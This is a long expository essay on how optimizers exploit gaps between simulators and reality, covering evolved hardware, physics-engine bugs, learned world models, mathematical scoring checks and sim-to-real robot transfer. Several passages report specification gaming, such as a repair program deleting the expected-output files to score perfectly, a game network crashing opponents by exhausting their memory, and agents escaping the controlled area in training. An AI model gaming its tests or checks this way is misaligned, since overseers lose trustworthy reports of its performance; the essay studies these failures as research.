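Bird and Layzell were interested in how living things acquire new senses. Small bones in the mammalian ear descend from parts that supported the gills of fish and later the jaw. Natural selection adapted these existing structures, which happened to transmit vibrations. The researchers saw the radio as a similar case, since nobody had put the copper tracks on the board to receive signals.

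Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation cannot produce a new sensor. They count a sensor as new only if the device, and not the experimenter, determines which features of the environment become useful signals. In a simulation, the programmer has to specify how each stimulus changes the state of each sensor and, as Jakobi noted, choose which parts of the environment to include. These choices fix the possible interactions between a simulated creature and its surroundings before the search begins, so the search can select and combine interactions but can't add new ones.

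Bird, Layzell and colleagues (2003), in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, explain the point with an analogy to an alphabet, using a classification of adaptive machines by the researcher Peter Cariani. The basic elements of a system are its letters. The Khepera robot, for instance, has eight infrared sensors and eight light sensors, each with 1,024 possible readings, and two wheels with 81 possible speeds. A search can form endless new words from these letters, but the radio added a letter. (Because of an editing error, the article first gave the impression that the researchers had made the aerial themselves. The journal printed a correction, which matters here because the argument depends on the circuits having done it.)

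Bird and Layzell give three conditions for a device that can form a new sensor:

- It is situated in the physical world.
- Its basic parts have no fixed functional roles.
- Those parts are sensitive to a wide range of stimuli.

An ordinary digital circuit meets the first condition, but its designers give each part one role and suppress that part's sensitivity to everything else. On Layzell's board, the transistors, switches and tracks could behave in any way physics allowed.

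Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had formed new sensors like this, an electrochemical "ear" that the British cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask placed small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a current through it. Threads of iron grew between the electrodes where the current was strongest. A thread conducts better than the solution, so it tended to draw more current, while a thread that carried none dissolved again. The total current was limited, so when one thread drew more, less was left for the others.

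A user trained the device by giving it more current when its output was satisfactory. This allowed more growth but did not specify its form. The threads were also sensitive to vibration, temperature, magnetic fields and the chemistry of the solution, and any of these could become an input if it affected the reward. In about half a day, Pask trained one assembly to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. He grew others that detected magnetism or differences in acidity. Pask got the senses he was rewarding, while Layzell wanted an oscillator and got a radio. In both cases, the material could respond in more ways than anyone had listed.

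### Would a simulation of full physics be different?

Bird and Layzell usually say that simulating new sensors is impossible in practice, but they also write that only physical systems can ever construct them. The experiment better supports the weaker claim. Bird called the radio an "intuition pump" in his interview with Salon, using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a vivid thought experiment. In their 2003 article, Bird and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not settled whether a purely computational process can generate new basic elements.

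If a programmer simulated the whole laboratory from the equations of electromagnetism and semiconductor physics, they would not need to list "copper tracks receive radio waves" as a possible interaction. The tracks would act as an aerial because any conductor does under those equations, and a search could discover this even if nobody had thought of it. The strong form of the argument therefore fails, because specifying the laws of a world is different from specifying everything that can happen in it.

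Taylor (2018) takes a similar position in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, a study of how evolution keeps producing novelty. He points out that when a physical system does something new, the laws of physics already allowed it, and the surprise reveals a deficiency in the observer's model. He argues that programmers can also give simulated worlds rich laws, though most such worlds so far have been very impoverished. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) adds that simulated organisms could evolve sensors nobody programmed if some of their components worked in several domains at once, such as a simulated copper track that both carried current and responded to radio waves.

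Accurate physical laws would still not be enough for a simulator to reproduce Layzell's results. SPICE already contained the law that governs current through a resistor, and the NOT gate failed in it only because the simulation lacked an oscilloscope. Similarly, perfect equations for radio waves would produce no signal in a simulated room without PCs. The programmer would have to include the PCs, the soldering iron and the people walking past, as well as any charge left on the board by the order of switching. The programmer would also have to measure each part. Layzell notes that most simulations assume a gain of 350 for the BC109, a common transistor, while real ones range from 200 to 800.

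A full-physics model would also require an enormous amount of computation. The real board needed about 8 milliseconds to load and test a circuit. Layzell found that modelling even a small subset of the physical properties of semiconductors severely limits the speed of evolution, and a full-physics model would have to include the rest of the room as well.

Simulating full physics would therefore save the programmer from listing interactions, but not from listing the objects present and their initial states. This is manageable when there are few objects and engineers know which ones matter. By 2004, evolutionary algorithms were designing useful radio antennas in simulators. A group at NASA Ames produced one for a satellite mission in ten hours on 35 computers. Derek Linden, who evolved antennas for military contractors, ran his designs through a second, more accurate simulator, then built and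 tested the promising ones. These searches found unfamiliar wire shapes for receiving radio waves, which the programmers had included in the simulators because they wanted antennas.

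## Simulated creatures and agents that exploited errors in their simulators

Layzell's circuits picked up real radio waves in the laboratory. A search inside a simulator can instead find mistakes in the simulator's physics, geometry or arithmetic. Many of the best-known cases come from Lehman and colleagues. Researchers now report similar cases in simulators that neural networks learn from data and in programs that check mathematical constructions.

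### How a physics engine can create energy

A physics engine is the part of a simulator that computes how objects move. Real motion is continuous, but the engine advances in steps, each a small fraction of a second long. In each step, a simple engine does three things:

1. It calculates the force on each body from the current positions, including a push from any surface that the body overlaps.
2. It multiplies the force by the length of the step, divides by the body's mass, and changes the velocity by the result.
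3. It moves the body in a straight line at the new velocity until the step ends.

The engine treats the force as constant during the step, although a real force would change as the body moved. It also checks for overlaps only once per step, so a fast body can travel well below the floor before the floor pushes back.

Suppose a 1 kg body reaches the simulated floor at 2 metres per second, with 2 joules of kinetic energy. This example ignores gravity. The floor acts as a stiff spring that pushes back with 1,000 newtons per metre of depth, and each step lasts 0.05 seconds. At the start of the first step the body is at the surface, so the force is zero and the body moves 0.1 metres down without slowing. At the start of the second step the body is 0.1 metres deep, so the engine applies 100 newtons upwards. Over 0.05 seconds this changes the velocity by 5 metres per second, from 2 downwards to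 3 upwards. The body leaves the floor with 4.5 joules, more than twice the energy it arrived with.

A real spring of this stiffness would have slowed the body gradually and stopped it at a depth of about 0.063 metres. The simulated body reached 0.1 metres at full speed, and a spring compressed that far stores 5 joules, energy that nothing had supplied. When the same calculation uses steps of 0.01 seconds, the body rebounds at 2.01 metres per second, an energy gain of about 1%.

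Let $k$ be the stiffness of the floor, $h$ the length of a step, $m$ the mass and $v$ the speed of arrival. If $kh^2/m$ is greater than 2, a body that starts at the surface leaves after a single push, at a speed of

$$v_{\text{out}} = v\left(\frac{kh^2}{m} - 1\right),$$

which is higher than $v$. In the example $kh^2/m$ is 2.5. Long steps, stiff surfaces and light bodies all make the error worse.

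Errors can also build up without any collision. Euler's method, the simplest way to advance a simulation, moves each body at the velocity it had when the step began. For a weight oscillating on a spring at $\omega$ radians per second, each step of $h$ seconds multiplies the total energy by $1 + (\omega h)^2$. With steps of 0.01 seconds, an oscillation of 1 radian per second gains about 1% in energy over a hundred steps. At 30 radians per second, or roughly five oscillations a second, the energy grows more than 5,000-fold in a hundred steps.

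### Creatures and agents that used free energy

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that controlled the joints. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator at first used Euler's method, which worked well for ordinary movements. But some creatures he was selecting for swimming twitched small body parts so quickly that integration errors gave them extra energy, and they moved through the water at unrealistic speeds.

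When Sims selected for jumping, creatures exploited a fault in the collision code. They knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way, and the engine's response threw them into the air. After he repaired these faults, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Nick Cheney and his colleagues later evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, their simulator set its time step by a rule of thumb, with finer steps for creatures with more cells, which it treated as less stable. Over the generations, the creatures shrank to a few cells and so received a coarse step. Their lowest cells then sank into the ground before the engine detected a collision, and the corrective force pushed them out again, as in the example above. This made the creatures vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. Cheney's team increased the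 damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a creature and changed the calculation of the time step.

A rule of thumb made the simulation's time step depend on the creature's body, so selection could act on the time step like any other trait, even though anyone looking at the set-up would have counted it as part of the apparatus.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which they learn by trial and error to earn more reward, have exploited physics engines too. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Baker and others, in which two teams played hide-and-seek with movable boxes, ramps and walls. In the first version the ground had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. Later, the seekers began to "surf" on top of boxes to reach the hiders' shelter, because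 the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders found that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle passed through the wall, where the seekers could no longer use it.

### The aircraft brake and the carbon atoms

Some exploits did not involve time steps. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brake that brings an aircraft to a stop when it lands on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect controllers almost at once, even for heavy bombers. After finding no error in the evolutionary algorithm, he began to suspect the simulator.

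The controllers were creating enormous forces, too large for the computer to store. The stored number then rolled over to zero, like a car's odometer passing its last digit. A force of zero meant no stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot, so the controller earned a perfect score for a landing that would have torn the aircraft apart. (Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow. Standard floating-point numbers overflow to infinity, and it is integers that roll over, so the exact mechanism is uncertain.)

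William Punch worked with physicists who wanted new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow cages known as buckyballs. They had a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and a search scored each arrangement by the energy the model calculated. The search put all the atoms at the same point, where the model gave a very low energy. The physicists patched the model to forbid this and ran the search again. It found another very low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

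The physicists wanted low energy, and the fault was in the model that calculated it, although Lehman and colleagues classify this case under badly specified fitness functions. A formula tested on realistic arrangements of atoms may have been accurate for all of them, but the search went beyond them. The first patch fixed only the one error that had been found.

### Programs that interfered with the test itself

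A simulated world runs on a computer, and some candidates have affected that computer. GenProg evolves repairs for faulty programs. In one set of experiments, its fitness function compared each candidate's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly received perfect scores, although they were still plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the text files, and the scoring code gave every candidate full marks because it had nothing to compare their output against.

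In a 1997 course at the University of Texas at Austin, students entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinite board. One program, an evolved neural network, could play on squares extremely far away. It won many games by making such a move early, because the opposing programs enlarged their stored board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed.

These exploits used channels that the testers had not modelled, rather than simulator artefacts. The deleted files and exhausted memory were real, and nobody had thought of them as part of the task. The principle that a simulator can show only what it represents therefore applies to the simulated world, but not to everything a program can do to the machine it runs on.

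### How the anecdotes were collected

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on digital evolution researchers' mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection, with the contributors of each published story as co-authors. This approach is good for getting the mechanisms of the exploits right because most accounts come from the people who ran the experiments.

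The anecdotes collected by Lehman and colleagues show that exploits occur in many kinds of simulator, but they don't show how often exploits occur or whether stronger optimizers cause more of them. Lehman and colleagues write that the diversity of the stories shows how common such surprises are, but nobody counted the runs that contained no exploit. The organisers also asked for surprises and chose the best ones, so dull cases had little chance of being printed. Researchers could submit only exploits that somebody had noticed. A creature that gained 3% from an integration error and otherwise walked normally would probably never have become an anecdote.

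The sequel by Dharna and colleagues has the same limits. Of its 26 stories, 16 are new first-hand accounts and the rest come from public sources.

### Simulators learned from data

A neural network can replace a hand-written simulator. It learns from recordings of earlier actions and their results to predict what an agent will observe after each action. Researchers call such a network a world model. An agent can then train on the world model's predictions, which often takes far fewer resources than training in the real environment.

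*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early example of a policy exploiting a learned simulator. The task is based on the video game *Doom*, and the agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 over 100 attempts counts as solving the task.

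Two networks learned from recordings of games in which an agent moved at random. The first learned to compress each image into a short list of numbers. The second learned to predict the next list and whether the agent would die. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a small controller entirely on these predictions.

In the first experiments, the agent found a way to move that kept the predicted monsters from firing at all in some runs. If a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that extinguished it, which is impossible in the actual game. The learned version of the game was only approximate and did not keep the number of monsters constant. The controller also received the prediction network's internal state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

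Their remedy was to make the predictions noisier. A setting called the temperature, $\tau$, controls how much randomness goes into each prediction. They trained agents at five temperatures and then tested them in the real game:

| Temperature $\tau$ | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
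| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent came close to the maximum score in the learned game, but in the real one it did no better than an agent moving at random. The best real score came at a temperature of 1.15, where the learned game was harder than the real one. Presumably the added noise made it hard for the agent to rely on any precise quirk of the predictions. Adding more noise lowered the real score.

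The scores in the learned game don't rank the agents fairly because the agents played versions of different difficulty. Still, a tester who saw only those scores would have had good reason to choose the agent trained at 0.10. Only tests in the real game could show that this agent was the worst of the five and that 1.15 was the best setting.

### Whether a better model would solve the problem

These results are eight years old, and world models have improved greatly since then. But *RENEW* (2026) still describes exploitation of the model as the central vulnerability of this kind of training. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect it to persist. It calls two models $\mathcal{T}$ and $\mathcal{T}'$ of the same task exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

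$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi),$$

where $J$ is the expected return, as before. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the simulator and $\mathcal{T}'$ is reality, then switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ looks like an improvement in the simulator and makes things worse in reality.

One might hope to build a cautious simulator that sometimes fails to distinguish a better policy from a worse one but never puts them in the wrong order. The paper proves that this is impossible whenever the available policies include some policy together with all small variations on it. Either the simulator ranks every pair of those policies exactly as reality does, or it reverses at least one pair. (The only exception is a model in which all the policies have equal value.)

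The proof considers small changes to a policy. If some change raises the return in one model and lowers it in the other, the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. If no policy has such a change, the two returns always rise and fall together, so the rankings are identical. The result holds even among policies that are close to the best possible.

The theorem does not say that a search will find the reversed pair, or that the reversal will be large enough to matter. The paper therefore also limits its size. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for what happens next. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the agent effectively plans over $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Both models agree on the order of any two policies, up to a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, if

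$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} < \sqrt{\varepsilon / \delta}.$$

Small prediction errors become more serious when the agent plans further ahead. If $\delta$ is 0.001, the tolerance needed over 10 steps is about 0.1, or 1% of the highest possible return. Over 100 steps it is about 10, or 10% of the highest possible return.

In *Dream-MPC* (2026), an agent learned to swing up a two-link pendulum, and the return it predicted stayed close to the return it received. The paper suggests that the agent avoided exploiting errors in its learned model because it looked only a short way ahead and made a new plan at every step. This was one simple task, and the paper notes that models of other environments may be less accurate.

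The theorem covers tasks with finitely many states and actions. It also assumes that the simulator and reality have the same states and actions, so it applies to wrong predictions about things the simulator includes, but not to channels the simulator leaves out.

### Robot policies trained on predicted video

Robotics researchers now use world models to train vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. The policy practises in the world model, which generates video predicting what the cameras would show, instead of on a real robot. In an example from *WoVR* (2026), the predicted video shows a successful grasp, but the real robot fails when attempting the same grasp. During training, the policy would have received a reward for the predicted success.

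The recordings are part of the cause. *WorldGuide* (2026) explains that a world model trained only on expert demonstrations has no examples of failure, so it tends to predict success whatever the robot does. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) finds that video models are particularly imprecise about attempts that nearly succeed.

Optimization then makes the errors more frequent. As a policy changes, it visits situations that the recordings did not cover. A fixed simulator fails most often in these situations, according to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026). A simulator that passes an accuracy test on old recordings can therefore become less accurate for the policy training in it.

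*World-VLA-Loop* retrains the world model on the behaviour of each improved policy. The paper reports gains of 36.7% and 26.6% in real-world success on two tasks after two rounds of retraining. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead estimates how reliable each predicted sequence is and gives less weight to the doubtful ones. Its estimates depend on hand-chosen warning signs, such as inconsistent depth, which the researchers acknowledge may miss some kinds of error.

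Adding randomness does not always help. Ha and Schmidhuber put noise into the predictions, but *WoVR+* (2026) finds that too much randomness in the robot's actions makes a video model's errors worse.

### Searches that exploited mathematical checks

AlphaEvolve's exploits go beyond the gaps between checkpoints. The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues attempted with it concerns the smallest constant $C$ for which every function $f$ satisfies

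$$\min_{0 \le t \le 1} \int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx \;\le\; C \left(\int |f(x)|\,dx\right)^2.$$

A function's score was the left side divided by the squared integral on the right. A high score would raise the known lower limit on $C$. Mathematicians had already proved that $C$ lies between 0.37 and 0.411, so no function's true score can exceed 0.411.

The scoring program estimated the integrals numerically from the function's values at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always eventually proposed a highly irregular one that exploited the estimate and received an impossibly high score. For instance, a function with very narrow spikes can have values at the sampled points that are very different from its average.

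Georgiev and colleagues say they would now restrict the search to step functions with a fixed step width, which had worked well on related problems. The integral of a step function is a finite sum, so a program doesn't have to estimate it from samples.

In this case the upper limit of 0.411 exposed the error. A false score of 0.38 would have been harder to recognise because it would have looked like a modest new result. Researchers also used AlphaEvolve in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), and they too had to watch for apparently perfect scores that came from a weak set of tests or a defect in the scoring.

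Mathematicians can deal with such errors by checking the final answer more strictly than the search did. AlphaEvolve found a way to place 593 equal spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions so that all touch it and none overlap, beating the previous record of 592. Rounding errors leave tiny overlaps in such an arrangement, so Georgiev and colleagues proved that an exact arrangement exists close by. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) converts its solution to exact fractions and recalculates everything. It replaces each logarithm with a fraction, rounded in the direction that cannot make the result look better than it is.

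Such checks are possible in mathematics because the true condition is a formal statement. Someone who evolves a walking robot has no exact definition of a real floor to check against, so they have to test the robot on one.

### How testers discovered the errors

Cheney's simulator had a poor rule for setting its time step before any creature exploited it, and Feldt's could already overflow if a force was large enough. The testers learned of these errors because an optimizer they ran against the simulator produced a candidate that used them. Feldt's experience led to proposals to use evolutionary search deliberately to find software bugs.

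Someone still has to watch what the candidates do. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about an early attempt to train agents to fight small battles in the video game *StarCraft II*. The rewards rose steadily, and the researchers thought training was going to plan. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's own AI, which was fairly competent, then took over the fighting.

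## Robots moved from simulation to hardware

A team that develops a robot controller in a simulator eventually has to try it on a real robot, which also responds to whatever the simulator left out. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, quote the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought it "a near certainty" that programs which work well on simulated robots will fail completely on real ones. Roboticists have since become much better at transferring controllers from simulation to hardware.

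### How much noise to simulate

Jakobi and colleagues worked with the Khepera, the small wheeled robot mentioned earlier. They measured how its wheels, infrared sensors and light sensors behaved and fitted equations to the results. Their simulator included the distance from each sensor to the nearest object, but not the height of objects, which did not seem to matter.

They evolved small neural networks for two tasks. The first was to cover as much ground as possible in a 50 cm square arena without hitting the walls or four cardboard cylinders. The second was to drive towards a desk lamp from the far end of a larger arena. They ran each task with three amounts of random noise in the simulated robot: none, the amount they had measured on the real one, and double that. With five runs for each combination, they had 30 networks to load onto the Khepera.

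The researchers gave each network two marks out of ten. The first was for the quality and robustness of its behaviour in simulation, and the second was for how closely the real robot's behaviour corresponded to it. The averages were as follows:

| Task | Noise in simulator | Behaviour | Correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
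| Obstacle avoidance | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Light seeking | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Light seeking | Measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Light seeking | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The measured noise level did best in every comparison, but the scores are subjective judgments by the people who built the simulator, and individual runs overlapped. In obstacle avoidance, correspondence scores ranged from 4 to 8 without noise and from 7 to 9 with measured noise. Two of the failures are more informative than the averages because the researchers worked out what caused them.

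One network that evolved without noise drove around the simulated arena forever by always turning exactly 90 degrees. The real Khepera robot never responds exactly the same way twice, so its turns were slightly off and it could not settle into the circuit. The network ignored the sensors on one side, so the robot eventually hit things.

The other network evolved with double noise and sought the light nearly perfectly in simulation. It used one sensor on each side, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, neither sensor received quite enough light to drive its wheel. In the simulator, the extra noise regularly pushed both readings over the threshold, and the robot moved forwards. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly, and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

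Both networks relied on simulator artefacts. The first relied on the robot repeating itself perfectly, and the second relied on noise that the real sensors did not produce. Adding more noise is therefore not a safe remedy.

### Jakobi's conditions for transfer

Two years later, Jakobi proposed a theory of when a controller will transfer from simulation to hardware. He based it on the observation that a simulator has to be accurate only about the features the controller relies on. The "base set" is his term for the interactions between robot and environment that the builder chooses to model from reality. "Implementation aspects" are the arbitrary values and processes that fill the gaps between those interactions.

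According to Jakobi, a controller will do its task on the real robot if it meets two conditions:

- It is "base set exclusive", meaning that it relies only on the features modelled from reality and ignores the implementation aspects.
- It is "base set robust", meaning that it can cope with the inaccuracies in the model of those features.

The builder can make evolution favour such controllers by randomly varying the simulator between trials. The implementation aspects should vary so much that no controller can rely on them. The base set should vary only a little, by roughly as much as the builder thinks the model might be wrong.

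Jakobi tested this with a T-shaped maze. A Khepera robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on one side, and had to turn towards that side at the junction. His simulator had no junction. When the virtual robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program rotated it 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of a second one. The robot then faced a wall with open corridor to either side, as it would in the real maze, but it also had a solid wall behind it, where the real maze has the opening to the first corridor.

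A controller that used the solid wall behind it as the cue to start its turn would do well in an ordinary simulator but miss the turn in the real maze. Jakobi therefore varied the sensor readings from that stretch of wall, using maximum values in some trials, low values in others, and random values in others. A controller's score was its average over ten trials, with a bonus of 100 points in each trial for a correct turn. If the controller detected its cue in only three trials, the bonus would add 30 points to its average. A controller that reacted to the wall in front could earn the bonus in every trial and add 100. Selection favours the second controller, and Jakobi never had to model what the rear sensors would read at a real junction.

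The variation has to happen between trials, because a controller can depend on noise that has the same form throughout every trial, as the jittering light seeker did.

Jakobi's simulator was about 300 lines of code. One evolutionary run took about four hours, while the same evaluations on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. He then tested one network 60 times in real mazes with corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide. The robot turned the right way every time, even in the 11 cm corridors, which were slightly narrower than the 13 to 23 cm corridors in the simulation.

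His second experiment used a larger robot with a camera, which had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square in a black arena. Overhead lamps flashed on and off at different frequencies. Jakobi modelled only the fact that a camera pixel reads 0 to 13 when pointed at a black wall and 14 or 15 when pointed at a white shape. He treated how the values arose within those ranges as an implementation aspect and varied it from trial to trial. The robot reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and in 97 of 100 with it on the left. One trial failed when Jakobi blocked the light while leaning over to polish the rails.

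Other researchers had already evolved controllers for the same task on the physical robot. Those controllers were about 80% reliable in certain lighting, stopped working when someone opened the blinds, and failed completely under the flashing lamps. Evolution on real hardware had let them depend on the usual conditions in one room, much as Thompson's circuit came to depend on one corner of a chip. A crude simulator with the right random variation produced more robust controllers.

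### The cost of ignoring the rest of the world

Jakobi acknowledged that a search on a real robot can build on any feature of the robot's surroundings, "whether or not we have thought of it", and that his method deliberately prevents this. He cited Thompson's work as an example of what a search without this restriction can find.

Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, measured correlated variation between sensors, which simulators of the time left out by giving each sensor independent noise. Meeden placed two light sensors an inch apart, each on its own circuit board with its own battery, and recorded them for a minute. Their readings had a correlation of 5% with a bulb one foot away, 85% with the bulb two feet away, and 98% in a dim room without the bulb. The separate batteries ruled out a shared power supply as the cause, and she presumed that the common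 variation came from the surroundings. A physical robot could exploit this correlation, which is absent from a simulation with independent noise.

She then evolved controllers that kept a Khepera facing a light, some with independent noise and some with partly shared noise. Both kinds performed much worse on the real robot, with no statistically significant difference between them. After further evolution on the robot, the controllers that had started with shared noise scored 0.795 on average and the others 0.763. That difference was significant, but it appeared only when the overall noise was 5%; at 10% the two kinds did about equally well. Independent noise left out a real correlation, but the omission mattered little for this task.

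### Learning which behaviours transfer

Jakobi's method requires the builder to decide in advance which parts of the simulator to trust. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux, in *The Transferability Approach* (2013), use the physical robot to find this out. They suggest that high simulated fitness and good transfer often conflict, because the controllers that score best tend to exploit phenomena that the simulator models badly. Their search therefore pursues both goals at once:

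1. An evolutionary algorithm scores every candidate in simulation.
2. From time to time, the researchers run one candidate on the real robot and measure the disparity, which is how far its real behaviour departs from its simulated behaviour.
3. A statistical model learns from these measurements to predict the disparity of candidates that have never run on the robot.
4. Selection favours candidates that combine high simulated fitness with low predicted disparity.

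They tried this on a small wheeled robot that had to navigate and a four-legged robot that had to walk. In both cases, about ten trials on the physical robot were enough to find efficient controllers that transferred well.

This approach can steer a search away from a simulator error that nobody has identified. If the simulator omits an effect that changes how fast, jerky gaits work on the real robot, the disparity will be high for those gaits, and the model can learn from that alone to avoid them. But the model predicts from a handful of trials, so it has little data on behaviours unlike those the robot has tried.

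### Domain randomization

Jakobi's random variation is now a standard technique called "domain randomization". A policy trains across many simulators with randomly varied parameters, such as mass, friction or lighting, so that it cannot rely on any one setting. Thompson planned to score each circuit on several varied chips for the same reason.

Josh Tobin and colleagues popularised the technique for robots that handle objects. According to *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026), their network grasped 92% of unfamiliar realistic objects in simulation and succeeded in 80% of its attempts to grasp real ones.

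In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) tested policies on two machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre and one that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They compared policies trained in a single simulator that used the manufacturer's values with policies trained with randomization, in many simulators with varied values. They trained all the policies with noisy sensor readings.

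The policies trained in the single simulator had solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they failed all but two trials with the ball and every trial with the pole. The policies trained with randomization transferred in most cases. Every policy had trained with sensor noise, so noise alone was evidently not enough for transfer, which fits Jakobi's advice to vary the simulator itself between trials.

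### Why the best simulated score is too high

Randomization does not make the simulated score an honest forecast. Muratore and colleagues identify an error that they call the "simulation optimization bias". Let $\xi$ stand for the parameters of one simulator, and let $J(\pi)$ be the average return of a policy $\pi$ over the whole distribution from which the parameters come. No one can run infinitely many simulators, so a training run draws $n$ of them and uses the average over that sample:

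$$\hat{J}_n(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi, \xi_i).$$

For a policy fixed in advance, this estimate is right on average. The optimizer, however, chooses its policy after the draw, and it chooses the one that scores highest on that particular sample. Some of its high score reflects the luck of the draw. The bias is

$$b_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_\pi \hat{J}_n(\pi)\right] - \max_\pi J(\pi) \ge 0.$$

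The chosen policy cannot have a higher $J$ than the best policy. On average, its score on the sample therefore overstates its performance over the whole distribution by at least $b_n$.

Suppose half of all simulators have a slippery floor, half have a floor with good grip, and a robot has three policies to choose from. A sprint scores 10 with good grip and 0 on a slippery floor, a skating motion scores the reverse, and a careful walk scores 8 on both. The walk is the best policy over the whole distribution because it averages 8, while the sprint and the skating motion each average 5.

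With a sample of one simulator, the optimizer picks the sprint or the skate, depending on the floor it happens to draw. Either way it reports a score of 10 for a policy whose true average is 5. With two simulators, half of all samples contain two floors of the same kind, and the optimizer makes the same mistake. The other half contain one of each, and it picks the walk. For larger samples, the averages are:

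| Simulators in sample | Best score on the sample | True score of the chosen policy | Bias $b_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 9.00 | 6.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 8.25 | 7.63 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 8.06 | 7.79 | 0.06 |

The bias shrinks in larger samples because a policy that happens to suit a few simulators must also score well in the others. Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias never grows, on average, as the sample gets larger. Leaving out each of $n+1$ simulators in turn gives $n+1$ groups of $n$. If the optimizer could choose a separate policy for each group, its average score would be at least as high as with one policy for all of them. The optimizer's best score therefore does not rise, on average, as simulators are added.

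Their training method uses this result. It trains a candidate policy on one sample of simulators, trains rival policies on fresh samples, and measures how far the candidate falls short of each rival on the rival's own simulators. If the shortfall might be too large, it starts again with bigger samples. It ends with an approximate statistical guarantee about how much the policy will lose in a new simulator from the same distribution.

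The real machine may not belong to that distribution. For any policy, the difference between its real return and its score on the sample has two parts:

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - \hat{J}_n(\pi) = \underbrace{\left[J(\pi) - \hat{J}_n(\pi)\right]}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{\left[J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J(\pi)\right]}_{\text{model}}.$$

More simulators reduce the first part but not the second, which does not contain $n$. Suppose a cable on the real floor catches the careful walker's feet and lowers its score from 8 to 3. If no simulator contains a cable, the walker scores 8 in all of them, and adding a million more like them would only make the tester more confident in that score.

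Varying a simulator's existing parameters can sometimes make up for effects it lacks. The rollers of Jakobi's camera robot slid along their rails because of a design fault, and its drive belts were loose. He modelled neither fault directly, but varied the robot's simulated momentum and speed enough to produce controllers that coped with both. This works when the missing effect resembles something already in the simulator, so random momentum would not have prepared a controller for a cable.

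*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that all known mathematical limits on the gap between simulation and reality under domain randomization assume, at a minimum, a finite set of possible actions. These limits therefore don't apply to most robots, whose motors accept a continuous range of commands.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

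Training on simulated data can now match training on real data for some difficult tasks. *Zero-HLM* (2026) describes humanoid robots that have to walk to a place and then handle objects there. A general-purpose robot model trained on 100 simulated demonstrations completed 43.3% of real attempts, and the same model trained on 100 real demonstrations completed 46.7%. The two versions also performed similarly in simulation, where the one trained on real data succeeded in 31 of 100 attempts and the one trained on simulated data in 39.

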